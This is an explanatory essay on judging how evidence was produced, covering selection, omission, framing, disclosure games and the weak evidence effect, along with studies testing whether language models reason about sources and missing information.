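# Training language models to reason about how a piece of evidence was produced

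## What it means to judge how evidence was produced

Most of what people know about the world reaches them secondhand, through things like articles, photographs and figures on posters. In each case, somebody observed something, decided what to pass on and how to present it, and published it, usually for a reason. Judging evidence by how it was produced means working out that history and taking it into account when deciding how much to believe. Historians and courts have long done this with documents and witnesses. Researchers now test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it too.

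The skill is easiest to see when nothing in the item is false. In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran the headline "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine", adding that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating why. The headline reached more than 20% of Facebook's American users, according to Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*. In April, Local 10's *Coroner* (2021) reported that the doctor had died of complications of immune thrombocytopenia, a condition that can cause internal bleeding. The medical examiner's office classed the death as natural and found no medical certainty that the shot had caused the disorder, which left the link possible but unproven.

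A reader can ask whether the headline was true, and it was. A reader can also ask what process would have put it on the screen. Suppose a million people get the shot, and suppose people like them die at a rate of 0.5% a year with or without it. About 190 of them will then die within two weeks of the shot by coincidence, and a newspaper needs only one. It will not run a story on a doctor who got the shot and felt fine. So a headline of this kind was likely to appear even if the vaccine was harmless, and it should move a reader's opinion of the vaccine rather little. (A death from this particular disorder is a rarer coincidence than a death from anything at all, so the case deserved its investigation. The headline did not mention the disorder.)

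Deliberately using this gap is called paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define in *Artful Paltering* as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". Nobody at the Tribune had to be paltering, though, because an editor who wanted only an interesting story would have picked the same one. A reader therefore has to think about the whole process and not just look for people trying to mislead.

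The production process consists of the observing, selecting, wording, editing and publishing that happen between an event and the item a reader sees, and the motives behind these steps. For example, a British poster from the 2000s carried the claim that more than 80% of dentists recommend Colgate. In January 2007 the Advertising Standards Authority, the UK's advertising regulator, ruled against it. Montes describes the case in *Colgate's 80% of dentists recommend claim under fire*. The observation was a telephone survey that let dentists name several brands, and they named one competitor almost as often as Colgate. Selection is the rule, stated or hidden, that decides which facts or cases reach the reader; the poster left out the competitor's figure. Framing is wording or emphasis that favours one conclusion without changing the reported facts. On a poster, "recommend" sounds like "prefer",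 and the regulator thought readers would assume that the other 20% of dentists recommended something else. The motive was to sell toothpaste, and the regulator thought the interviewers' scripts had not made it clear enough that Colgate was the client. Colgate maintained that the survey supported the claim, and perhaps it did if the claim is read literally.

Nobody altered the number itself. Alteration is a change to an item after it was made, such as cropping, splicing, or attaching a false caption to a genuine photograph. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and who has handled it. Evidence lineage is the path from an original observation to a report, and it shows whether two reports are independent. For example, ten newspapers that reprint one agency's dispatch supply only one observation.

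### Bayes' rule with the process written in

Bayes' rule is the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a belief. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, it multiplies the odds on H by a number called the likelihood ratio, which measures the force of the evidence. With the production process written in, the ratio is:

P(E given H and the process) ÷ P(E given not-H and the process)

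Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. An ordinary diner praises a good restaurant with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the diner's praise moves the odds that the restaurant is good from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50% to 75%. A reviewer paid by the restaurant praises it with probability 0.95 if it is good and 0.90 if it is bad. That ratio is about 1.06, so the same words from the paid reviewer raise the probability only to about 51%. The paid reviewer is more likely than the diner to praise a good restaurant, but the review is weak evidence because a bad restaurant would very likely have been praised too.

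Usually the reader does not know whether the reviewer was paid. If paid and unpaid reviewers are equally likely, the probability of praise is 0.925 for a good restaurant and 0.6 for a bad one, so praise raises the reader's belief that the restaurant is good to about 61%. Because paid reviewers praise more, it also raises the probability that this reviewer was paid from 50% to about 61% (the two figures match by coincidence). Learning about the process can also shift the starting odds, which the ratio does not include, for instance if good restaurants have less need to buy reviews.

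A ratio of one means the evidence has no bearing on the claim, and a ratio below one means it counts against the claim it appears to support. LibreTexts' *Sometimes we mean more than we say* retells an old story that illustrates this. A ship's captain writes in the logbook that the mate is drunk. On his next watch, the mate writes, "Today, 14th October, the captain is not drunk." The entry is true, but nobody would expect to find it in the log of a ship with a reliably sober captain, so a stranger reading it will conclude that the captain drinks. A stranger who also knows about the quarrel should reconsider, because a mate with a grudge might write the line whatever the captain's habits, and that possibility moves the ratio back towards one.

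Readers need to consider how a statement was produced even when the informant is honest. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which somebody rolls a fair die and truthfully tells you either that the result is in {1,2,3,4} or that it is in {3,4,5,6}. After a 3 or a 4, both statements are true, and the informant picks one at random. If you hear "{1,2,3,4}", the chance of a 3 or a 4 is one third, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to that statement and a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time. If you only ruled out 5 and 6, you would wrongly conclude that the chance is one half.

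Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the mistake as working in a "naive space", one that contains the possible facts but leaves out the protocol by which someone reveals them. People make the same mistake in the Monty Hall puzzle, where a game-show host who knows what is behind each door opens one with a goat behind it. *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* traces related puzzles, in which one learns that "at least one" of two things has some property, to the same neglect of how the information was obtained. Statisticians have shown that this neglect is harmless under "coarsening at random", where every outcome compatible with the statement would have led to that statement with equal probability. This condition holds automatically if the possible statements never overlap, as when the informant only ever says "odd" or "even". In the die example,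 no way of choosing between the two statements satisfies it, and Grünwald and Halpern show that in general it holds "rather infrequently". Evidence filtered by an interested party commonly violates the condition.

Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge a practical problem with the rule, which is that the probabilities in the larger space are not always clear. Nobody can say, for example, how likely a given newspaper would be to run a given headline if a vaccine were safe. This limits the rule's use for calculating probabilities more than its use for checking reasoning. A reader who can say only that the paid reviewer would have praised the place either way can already move most of the way from 75% to 51%.

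### Source criticism and epistemic vigilance

Historians use source criticism, in which they ask who made a document, when, from what knowledge and for what purpose, before using it as evidence. The classic manual, *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1906), divides this work into two parts, with the aim of tracing every step from the document back to the event. In external criticism, historians ask where the document came from and whether it is still in the state in which its author left it. In internal criticism, they ask what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he had good grounds for believing it.

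The way textual scholars treat manuscripts is still a good example of how to trace evidence to its source. Suppose twenty copies of a lost text survive, and eighteen have one wording where two have another. Counting copies is a mistake, because seventeen of the eighteen may have been copied from the eighteenth, which would leave that wording with only one independent source. Scholars detect this by looking for shared errors, since copyists who work independently do not all make the same mistakes in the same places.

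Langlois and Seignobos thought that criticism goes against the mind's normal tendency, and that students have to learn it as swimmers learn not to thrash about. Psychologists have since argued nearly the opposite. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed by others. Vigilance here means adjusting trust in a message to the competence and motives of its sender, so people can be vigilant and still trust others, though not blindly. They compare this to a crowded street, where people walk calmly among strangers because everyone is casually watching everyone else.

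Sperber and colleagues hold that a reliable informant must be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Informants often meet only one of these conditions. Joan may be the right person to ask about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one, because her motive has changed even though her knowledge hasn't. Both defects weaken the evidence by moving the likelihood ratio towards one. A diner with no sense of taste praises good and bad restaurants alike, and a reviewer paid by the restaurants does nearly the same. The remedies differ, however, because better access to the facts would help the diner but not the reviewer. Sperber and colleagues also distinguish vigilance towards the source from vigilance towards the content, and understanding a message from accepting it.

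Experiments differ on how vigilant people are. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had participants read statements about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if the mind accepts first and checks later. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from a Monishna not being a star. When later experiments used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Even three-year-olds seem to prefer competent and well-meaning informants. The evolutionary account of vigilance is more contested, and *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defends it against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian. The French historians may also have been right,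 because toddlers judge a person in front of them, while a student in an archive has only the paper.

Adults can discount a source, and can even treat its claim as evidence that the claim is false. In *Rationality, Pragmatics, and Sources*, Collins (2017) had 91 people rate how convincing some claims were from 0 to 10, then rate them again after learning who made each one. A claim about an oven, for instance, came either from a baker or from a salesperson on commission. Reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by about 0.7. A second experiment with 79 people gave the same pattern. In Bovens and Hartmann's formal model of testimony, an unreliable source speaks at random, so its word can never make a claim less believable. The lower ratings fit better with Olsson and Angere's rival model, which allows for sources whose claims are evidence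 of the opposite. The ratings do not show whether people were responding to ignorance or self-interest, because the unreliable sources included both a used-car salesperson and a five-year-old with a toy weather station.

### How developers train language models, and how the models receive documents

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, software runs an enormous collection of text through the network and adjusts its numerical settings, or parameters, to make it better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next word fragment). The collection includes encyclopedias, press releases, propaganda and gossip, and the objective is always to predict the text, whether or not it is true.

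Post-training is any training after this first pass. Developers train the model on examples of good answers or on people's choices between pairs of answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a rule scores each one, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether an answer agrees with the supplied document, training favours agreement with the document, regardless of who wrote it.

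The parameters normally stay fixed once people are using the model, so new information comes in through the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. In a system with retrieval, software searches the web or a database and pastes the documents it finds into the prompt. The model then receives the user's question and, for example, a page from a ministry's website as one stream of text. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can include a remark that the ministry has an interest in the matter, but the remark may not affect the answer.

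### Why checking the facts is not enough

A fact-checker compares a claim with a trusted reference and returns a verdict. The headline about the doctor passes this check. So does the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election, which said that military ballots, mostly votes for Donald Trump, had been discarded. Its headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump, as the researcher Jennifer Allen points out in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

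Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure how much such items matter. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories, recorded the effect on their intention to get vaccinated, and used the results to predict the effect of the vaccine headlines that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout. False stories were more persuasive per view. But Walsh reports that content flagged by fact-checkers drew 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, and the doctor headline alone drew over six times as many views as all the flagged content. The researchers estimated that accurate but vaccine-sceptical stories had 46 times the total effect of flagged misinformation. That estimate relies on stated intentions, and Penn Engineering describes the accompanying figure of about three million lost vaccinations as a back-of-the-envelope one. The view figures are direct counts,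 and a filter that catches only falsehoods would have missed nearly all of the unflagged content.

Automated fact-checking has the same gap for a different reason. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) notes that studies typically assume a single trustworthy source, such as Wikipedia or scientific journals. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that reads the web for its users. In Schlichtkrull's preliminary tests, a popular chatbot with web search denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. He proposed giving models a short background check on each outlet, covering matters such as ownership, funding and past failures. Models at the time were poor at writing these checks. GPT-3.5-turbo recalled 22.7% of the facts in human-written versions, and 26.1% when it could use Google.

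Those models are long gone, but the need to judge how evidence was produced has grown as people hand over more of their reading. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models increasingly work inside systems where others produce the important information, so their decisions should take into account where information came from and whether sources depend on one another. Blanket scepticism doesn't meet this need, because it lowers trust in sound and unsound evidence alike, though it can pass for critical judgment. A model that treats every restaurant review as paid for learns almost nothing from any of them, including the honest ones.

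A model can know which source is better and still not use that knowledge. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (October 2026) gave 13 models contradictory reports from two sources, along with each source's record of past accuracy. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. They measured recognition (naming a flaw or cue when asked) separately from use (letting it change the final judgment). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which report it backed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and switched sides every time. The disputes had no correct answer, so switching every time is not a perfect score, but never switching is hard to defend when only the records changed. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, also had perfect recognition, but the swap shifted its choices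 by only 6.3 percentage points. Its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether the reports rested on independent evidence, so a model can neglect one part of how evidence was produced and give great weight to another.

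## What was selected and what was left out

Every report leaves things out. A landlord who advertises a flat in forty words omits nearly everything about it, and most of the omissions are harmless. If he writes that the flat is dry when the walls are damp, that is false. If he calls the tiny bedroom "cosy", he is framing, since the reader still hears about the bedroom. If he describes the new kitchen and doesn't mention the damp, he has misled by selection. One way to tell these apart is by what would fix the advertisement. A falsehood needs correcting and a slanted phrase needs rewording, but the sentence about the kitchen can stay as it is, as long as the landlord adds that the walls are damp.

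Readers see the facts that were selected and have to work out the rule used to select them. The same facts can mean very different things under different rules.

### Three favourable results out of ten

Suppose researchers run ten independent tests of a claim. Each test favours the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A reader who initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false sees three of the results, all favourable.

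| How the three results reached the reader | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drew three results blindly | 0.343 | 0.027 | 12.7 | 93% |
| An advocate picked any three favourable ones | 0.998 | 0.617 | 1.6 | 62% |
| An advocate showed every favourable one | 0.009 | 0.267 | 0.03 | 3% |

If the three results had been drawn blindly, the reader would have seen them whatever they showed. The probability that all three favour the claim is 0.7³ if the claim is true and 0.3³ if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 12.7.

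An advocate who wants three favourable results can find them whenever at least three of the ten tests came out favourable. That is nearly certain if the claim is true, but it also happens 62% of the time if the claim is false. The reader therefore learns only that there were at least three favourable results, which is likely whether or not the claim is true.

If the advocate showed every favourable result, the other seven went against the claim. Exactly three successes in ten is very unlikely if the claim is true but fairly common if it is false. The likelihood ratio of true to false is (0.3/0.7)⁴, or about 0.03, so the three favourable results, though accurate, should leave the reader almost sure that the claim is false.

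The number of tests also matters. An advocate with only three tests can't select among them, so the ratio goes back to 12.7. With twenty tests it falls to 1.04, because twenty tests of a false claim would almost always include at least three favourable results. Readers face the same problem when a drug company publishes only its successful trials, and they may not know how many trials there were.

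A reader who doesn't know the selection rule can average over the possible rules, as with the restaurant reviewer who may or may not be paid. If a blind draw and an advocate picking any three are equally likely at first, the ratio is 2.1 and belief in the claim rises to 68%. The probability that an advocate chose the evidence rises from 50% to 81%, because an advocate nearly always shows three successes out of three, which a blind draw seldom produces.

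### The Monty Hall problem and the reporting protocol

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. In the standard version, the host knows where the car is and always opens a door that the contestant didn't pick and that has a goat behind it, choosing at random if there are two. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, and switching wins with probability two thirds.

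Suppose instead that the host trips and knocks open door 2 or door 3 at random, and the contestant sees the same goat behind door 3. The host was equally likely to hit door 3 wherever the car was, so switching makes no difference. A spiteful host might show the contestant that same goat but offer a switch only to those who have already picked the car, in which case switching always loses.

A reporting protocol specifies what the informant would have revealed in each possible situation. The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that the usual rule for updating on new information is justified only when such a protocol is in place beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern's larger space is a way of writing one down. Readers seldom know the full protocol, but they can often rule some out, such as an advertiser choosing its customer testimonials at random.

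### Missing data, survivors and colliders

Statisticians deal with selection under the heading of missing data. Data are "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can see. For example, young people may skip a health survey more often than old people, but if the analyst knows everyone's age, she can give more weight to the young people who did reply. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when heavy drinkers skip the question about drinking. In the ten-tests example, the seven hidden results are missing at random under the blind draw and not at random under either advocate. (Coarsening at random, the condition that the die example violated, is a generalisation of missing at random.)

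In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) point out that random error shrinks as a sample grows but selection bias doesn't, so selection bias can become the main source of error. They include the selection step in the statistical model by simulating a population and the process that decides who ends up in the data, then training a neural network to estimate the population's features from the selected data alone. They applied this method to a five-round study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich. In the third round, it estimated a prevalence of 5.96%, compared with 6.70% from the standard method of reweighting participants. In the fifth, it estimated 11.73%, compared with 11.19%, so the correction can go in either direction. Their method was more accurate on simulated data, where they knew the right answer.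 It still requires someone to specify the selection rule, which a reader of ordinary documents usually doesn't know.

Survivorship bias arises when only the survivors of some process reach the observer. In the best-known story, the statistician Abraham Wald looked at the bullet holes in bombers returning from missions in the Second World War. Some parts of the aircraft had many holes and others almost none, because bombers hit in those other parts had not come back. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price, 2026) uses the story to introduce the subject and notes that it may be apocryphal.

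Price treats survivorship bias as one form of collider bias. A collider is anything with two or more causes. Choosing cases by the value of a collider can make its causes look related when they are independent. Suppose half of all restaurants have good food and, independently, half have a good location, and those with neither close. Among the survivors, every restaurant in a bad location has good food, but only half of those in good locations do. A diner might conclude that a good location makes cooks lazy, when the closures produced the whole pattern.

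Selection can also hide a real connection. In another of Price's examples, two rare diseases of mice both come from abnormalities in the genes for white hair. A laboratory that breeds only white mice will find no correlation between the diseases, but it would find one if it also kept grey mice.

Language models can acquire a version of this problem in training. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that training text may overrepresent large, well-known and surviving firms, so that a model's idea of companies in general is partly based on the ones that lasted. Such a model could have trouble recognizing how a list of surviving firms differs from companies in general.

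### When silence is bad news

In the third row of the table, most of the information came from the results that the advocate did not show. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a general argument that, under certain conditions, anyone who stays silent reveals that the news is bad.

Suppose an inspector gives every restaurant a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, all equally common, and owners decide whether to put the certificate in the window. If no one displayed a certificate, customers would assume an average grade of 3, so owners with a 4 or a 5 display theirs. Customers then infer that an empty window means a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so owners with a 3 display theirs too. An empty window now means 1.5 on average, so owners with a 2 do the same. Only owners with a 1 have nothing to gain from displaying their certificate, so customers can infer that an empty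 window means a 1.

The argument needs several premises, and it weakens in a different way as each one fails:

- The owner has a grade, and customers know it. If the inspector has visited only half the restaurants and customers can't tell which, an empty window may be innocent. Owners with a 1 or a 2 can then hide among the uninspected, and an empty window means about 2.6.
- Owners cannot forge certificates. If they can, a 5 in the window means little, and so does its absence.
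- Displaying costs nothing. If it carries a fee, owners with middling grades may decide that it isn't worth paying.
- Every owner wants customers to believe in the highest possible grade, and customers know this.
- Customers follow the reasoning through, and owners expect them to. If customers treat an empty window as a 3, an owner with a 2 is right to leave it empty.

An omission is most informative when the reader knows that the author had the fact, that it mattered, and that the author would have included a favourable version. Outside the laboratory, the first of these conditions probably fails most often. A press release that doesn't mention side effects may come from a company that found some and left them out, or from one that hasn't looked for any. The author may also have run out of room.

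The last premise fails too. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a disclosure game of this kind in the laboratory, with numbers in place of grades. Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, at least until they had received repeated feedback. Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* found something similar when participants estimated a quantity from a selected set of signals. A substantial fraction just averaged the signals they saw, and many did not seem to think of the missing ones at all.

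### Why weak evidence can backfire

Weakly favourable evidence can count against a claim when the person presenting it offers nothing stronger. If a prosecutor's whole case is one witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before, because a prosecutor with anything better would have used it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) explains it as a sensible inference about how the speaker chose what to present.

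Researchers tested the idea with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above or below five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, and each may reveal one. If all whole-inch lengths are equally likely, the chance that the average exceeds five inches starts at 47%, which is below half because the average can be exactly five. Suppose the "longer" contestant then reveals a six-inch stick. If that stick had been drawn at random, it would raise the chance to 54%. But if the contestant always reveals the longest stick, the other four are six inches or shorter, and the chance drops to about 3%.

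Real speakers may be less single-minded, so Barnett and colleagues let the strength of the motive vary. In their model, the probability that a contestant reveals stick u is proportional to

L(goal | u)^β

where L is the belief that u would produce in someone who took it at face value, and β measures how hard the contestant is trying to persuade. At β = 0 every stick is equally likely to appear and the judge can take it at face value. As β grows, the contestant almost always shows the most persuasive stick, and more and more sticks count against the side that shows them.

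The experiment's 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, then judged a contest themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Two thirds expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in that side fell to 34.7, while the other participants stayed at 50.1. The model that allowed for these two groups fitted the data best, with β at about 2.3, though its lead over the alternatives was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Barnett and colleagues measured expectations but did not manipulate them, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid.

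This result is a little hard to reconcile with Enke's. One difference is that everyone in the Stick Contest knew that there were exactly five sticks and that the contestant had chosen among them. People may reason well about a selection rule when the setting makes it obvious.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

Most experiments on language models and omission test a more basic skill, whether a model can notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and sets of changes to computer code. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing, and 100 is perfect. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash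 had the highest average, 71.2, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the computer code. Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into the documents. They scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing in the input to draw on. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, without extended reasoning, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1. These gains fit the explanation, but the placeholders also show where the gaps are, which would help any reader.

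These scores are old. Gemini-2.5-flash still ranks first on AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, and none of the 14 models listed is newer than 2025. As Fu and colleagues say, a simple program could solve the task, so a model that can run code doesn't need to find the deletions by reading. The task also involves no inference about selection, because the deletions were random and the model was given the original.

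A newer and more practical test concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Companies often check these notes with a second model, called a judge. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes in which one was sound and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge setups using OpenAI's GPT models, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The judge their own company uses in production reached 0.52 on omissions. A Google model showed the same gap.

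Asking the judge more firmly, asking it eight times, and having software optimise the prompt did not fix this. Replacing the question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific checks did help. The judge first listed the facts established in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. The eight basic judges answered without reasoning first, to match the budgets companies work to, so their coin-flip results don't necessarily show the best the models could do.

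Raw detection rates can hide this weakness in stronger models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review answer keys, some with wrong entries added and some with correct entries removed. Small models caught the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. On one set of keys, a frontier model caught 94% of additions and 64% of omissions, but it also suggested missing entries for 54% of the keys that had nothing missing. Subtracting false alarms leaves 9 percentage points for omissions, which is hard to tell from zero, and 30 for additions. On a second set, the model suggested missing entries more often when nothing was missing than when something was. A reviewer that always suspects an omission will be right whenever there is one, and the frontier model shows a mild form of this blanket scepticism.

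### Omissions in the news

Most of what a headline leaves out doesn't matter. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when an omission does matter. Its benchmark, MM-Misleading, has 6,000 news previews of the kind people see on social media, each a headline with an image. A preview counts as misleading if it gives a substantially different impression of the event from the full article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article focuses on public worry that the operations are sweeping up ordinary immigrants.

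The tested model receives the preview and the full article and classifies the preview as misleading or sound. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B caught 42% of the misleading previews and passed 95% of the sound ones. A version that reasons before answering caught 71% but passed only 68%, so much of its gain came from flagging more previews of both kinds. The far larger Qwen3-VL-235B caught 76% and passed 96%. One older model, LLaVA-7B, passed every preview. After training on examples that contrasted the impressions given by the preview and the full article, the 8B model caught 88% and passed 84%.

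Li and colleagues used two other models, Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-4.1, to label the previews and kept only those on which both agreed. Human annotators confirmed the labels more than 94% of the time. But excluding the disputed cases makes the test easier than judging real news previews. The model can also compare the preview with the article to find what was left out, whereas someone scrolling past the headline about the healthy doctor saw only the preview.

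*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the case where nobody supplies the missing facts. Their system, OmiGraph, gathers articles on similar topics from the preceding days, three in their example, and compares them with the target article sentence by sentence. A language model then proposes why the target left something out, for instance "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A further network combines these guesses with the text and passes the result to an existing misinformation detector. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.3% across an English and a Chinese dataset.

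A proposed reason for an omission is a hypothesis about the selection rule, so OmiGraph comes closer to the ten-tests problem than a comparison of two texts does. The accuracy figure measures only whether articles were correctly judged to be misinformation, not whether the proposed reasons were right. An editor short of space can omit the same facts as one with an agenda. Earlier coverage is also an imperfect guide to what the writer knew.

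### Whether models reason about the selection rule

Models seem able to do basic updating on evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when shown a series of flips from a biased coin, though nobody was choosing which flips to show them. The models' errors came mostly from poor starting assumptions.

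*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) included a test with a real selection rule. Models wrote stories after receiving a secret word, and in one condition they were told to avoid anything associated with it. A guesser then chose between two answers, so chance was 50%. For GPT-5.4 the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time, so anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 91% of the time. The stories must have given the secret away, because GPT-5.4 had avoided the word so thoroughly that the omission was detectable.

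The researchers then told the guesser to look for conspicuous absences. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 42.9%, still below chance. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 25.0% to 59.5% and xAI's Grok 4 from 30.3% to 69.8%, but the other three models with results stayed below 50%. The hint nearly stated the selection rule, but for the most part it only kept the guesser from being fooled and did not help it use the available information.

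Collider reasoning, which concerns independent causes of the same effect, is also part of this skill. When an effect has occurred, learning that one possible cause was present should usually make the other seem less likely, an inference called explaining away. The same link between independent causes misled the diner about restaurant locations. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models 11 problems of this type that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. They measured explaining away as the drop in one cause's judged probability when the other turns out to be present. The drop was about 0.1 for the students and considerably larger for most models. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

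The problems gave no base rates, so they have no exact right answers, but the models' judgments went in the right direction, often more consistently than the students' did. However, the models didn't have to do the hardest part, because the prompt stated the causes and said that the effect occurred. A reader of selected evidence must first notice the selection. Dettki and colleagues also found that most models treated the listed causes as nearly the only ones, while people allowed more for unmentioned causes. That habit could be a handicap when important information has been left out.

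*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can work back from a selected sample. In it, 30 models designed drones that had to survive bad weather and enemy attack. The models could see damage only on the drones that came back. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives away the drone's position, so the survivors tend to have broken antennas. A designer who takes this damage as a sign of weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones. Each model could send out up to 200 drones in small batches before submitting a final design, which then flew 1,000 times.

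The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, kept 68.0% of its drones, while the best possible designs keep 78% to 85%. When Chen and colleagues used balanced data instead of data from survivors only, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% for models that experimented over many turns, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that answered in one go. This comparison is the most useful result here because it suggests that the models were taking the survivors' damage too much at face value. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which scored 66.8% on its normal setting and 65.4% on its highest.

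The drone game also demands skill at designing experiments, so a low score can have other causes, and other models graded the written explanations. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The tested models' actions reveal at least as much as their explanations. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tried a weak antenna, saw 70% of its drones survive, and then submitted a design with the antenna strengthened again. A cleaner test would show a model the same three favourable results each time and change only the stated rule for choosing them, because whoever sets the rule can calculate the right answer. Economists' models of strategic disclosure would suit this test well, but *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses them to measure how well language models choose information to sway someone else.

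## The same results worded to favour a conclusion

Suppose a trial shows no clear difference between a new drug and an old one. Its investigators can report the same figures and write either that the new drug "was as effective as" the old one, which suggests success, or that it "was not more effective", which suggests failure. The choice between these phrases is a matter of framing. Readers of framed evidence still have the facts and can, in principle, ignore the wording, whereas they have to guess at what is missing when evidence has been selected.

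### Equivalent wordings and shifts of emphasis

In the purest cases, two wordings state the same fact. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under A, while B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose A.

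Tversky and Kahneman argue that people see outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and are usually more willing to gamble over losses. The word "saved" tends to make people compare the outcome with 600 deaths, while "die" tends to make them compare it with no deaths.

The two wordings are equivalent only if readers take the numbers as exact. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", has a good reason to prefer the first. But similar effects appear when people hear either the chance of surviving an operation or the chance of dying from it, even though each figure determines the other.

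A listener can learn something about a speaker from which of two equivalent wordings the speaker chooses. Suppose doctors who favour an operation quote its survival rate 80% of the time, and doctors who have doubts about it do so 40% of the time. If a patient thinks the two attitudes are equally likely and then hears "90% survive", the patient should raise the probability that this doctor favours the operation from 50% to 67%. The patient's estimate of the survival rate should be 90% whether the doctor says "90% survive" or "10% die".

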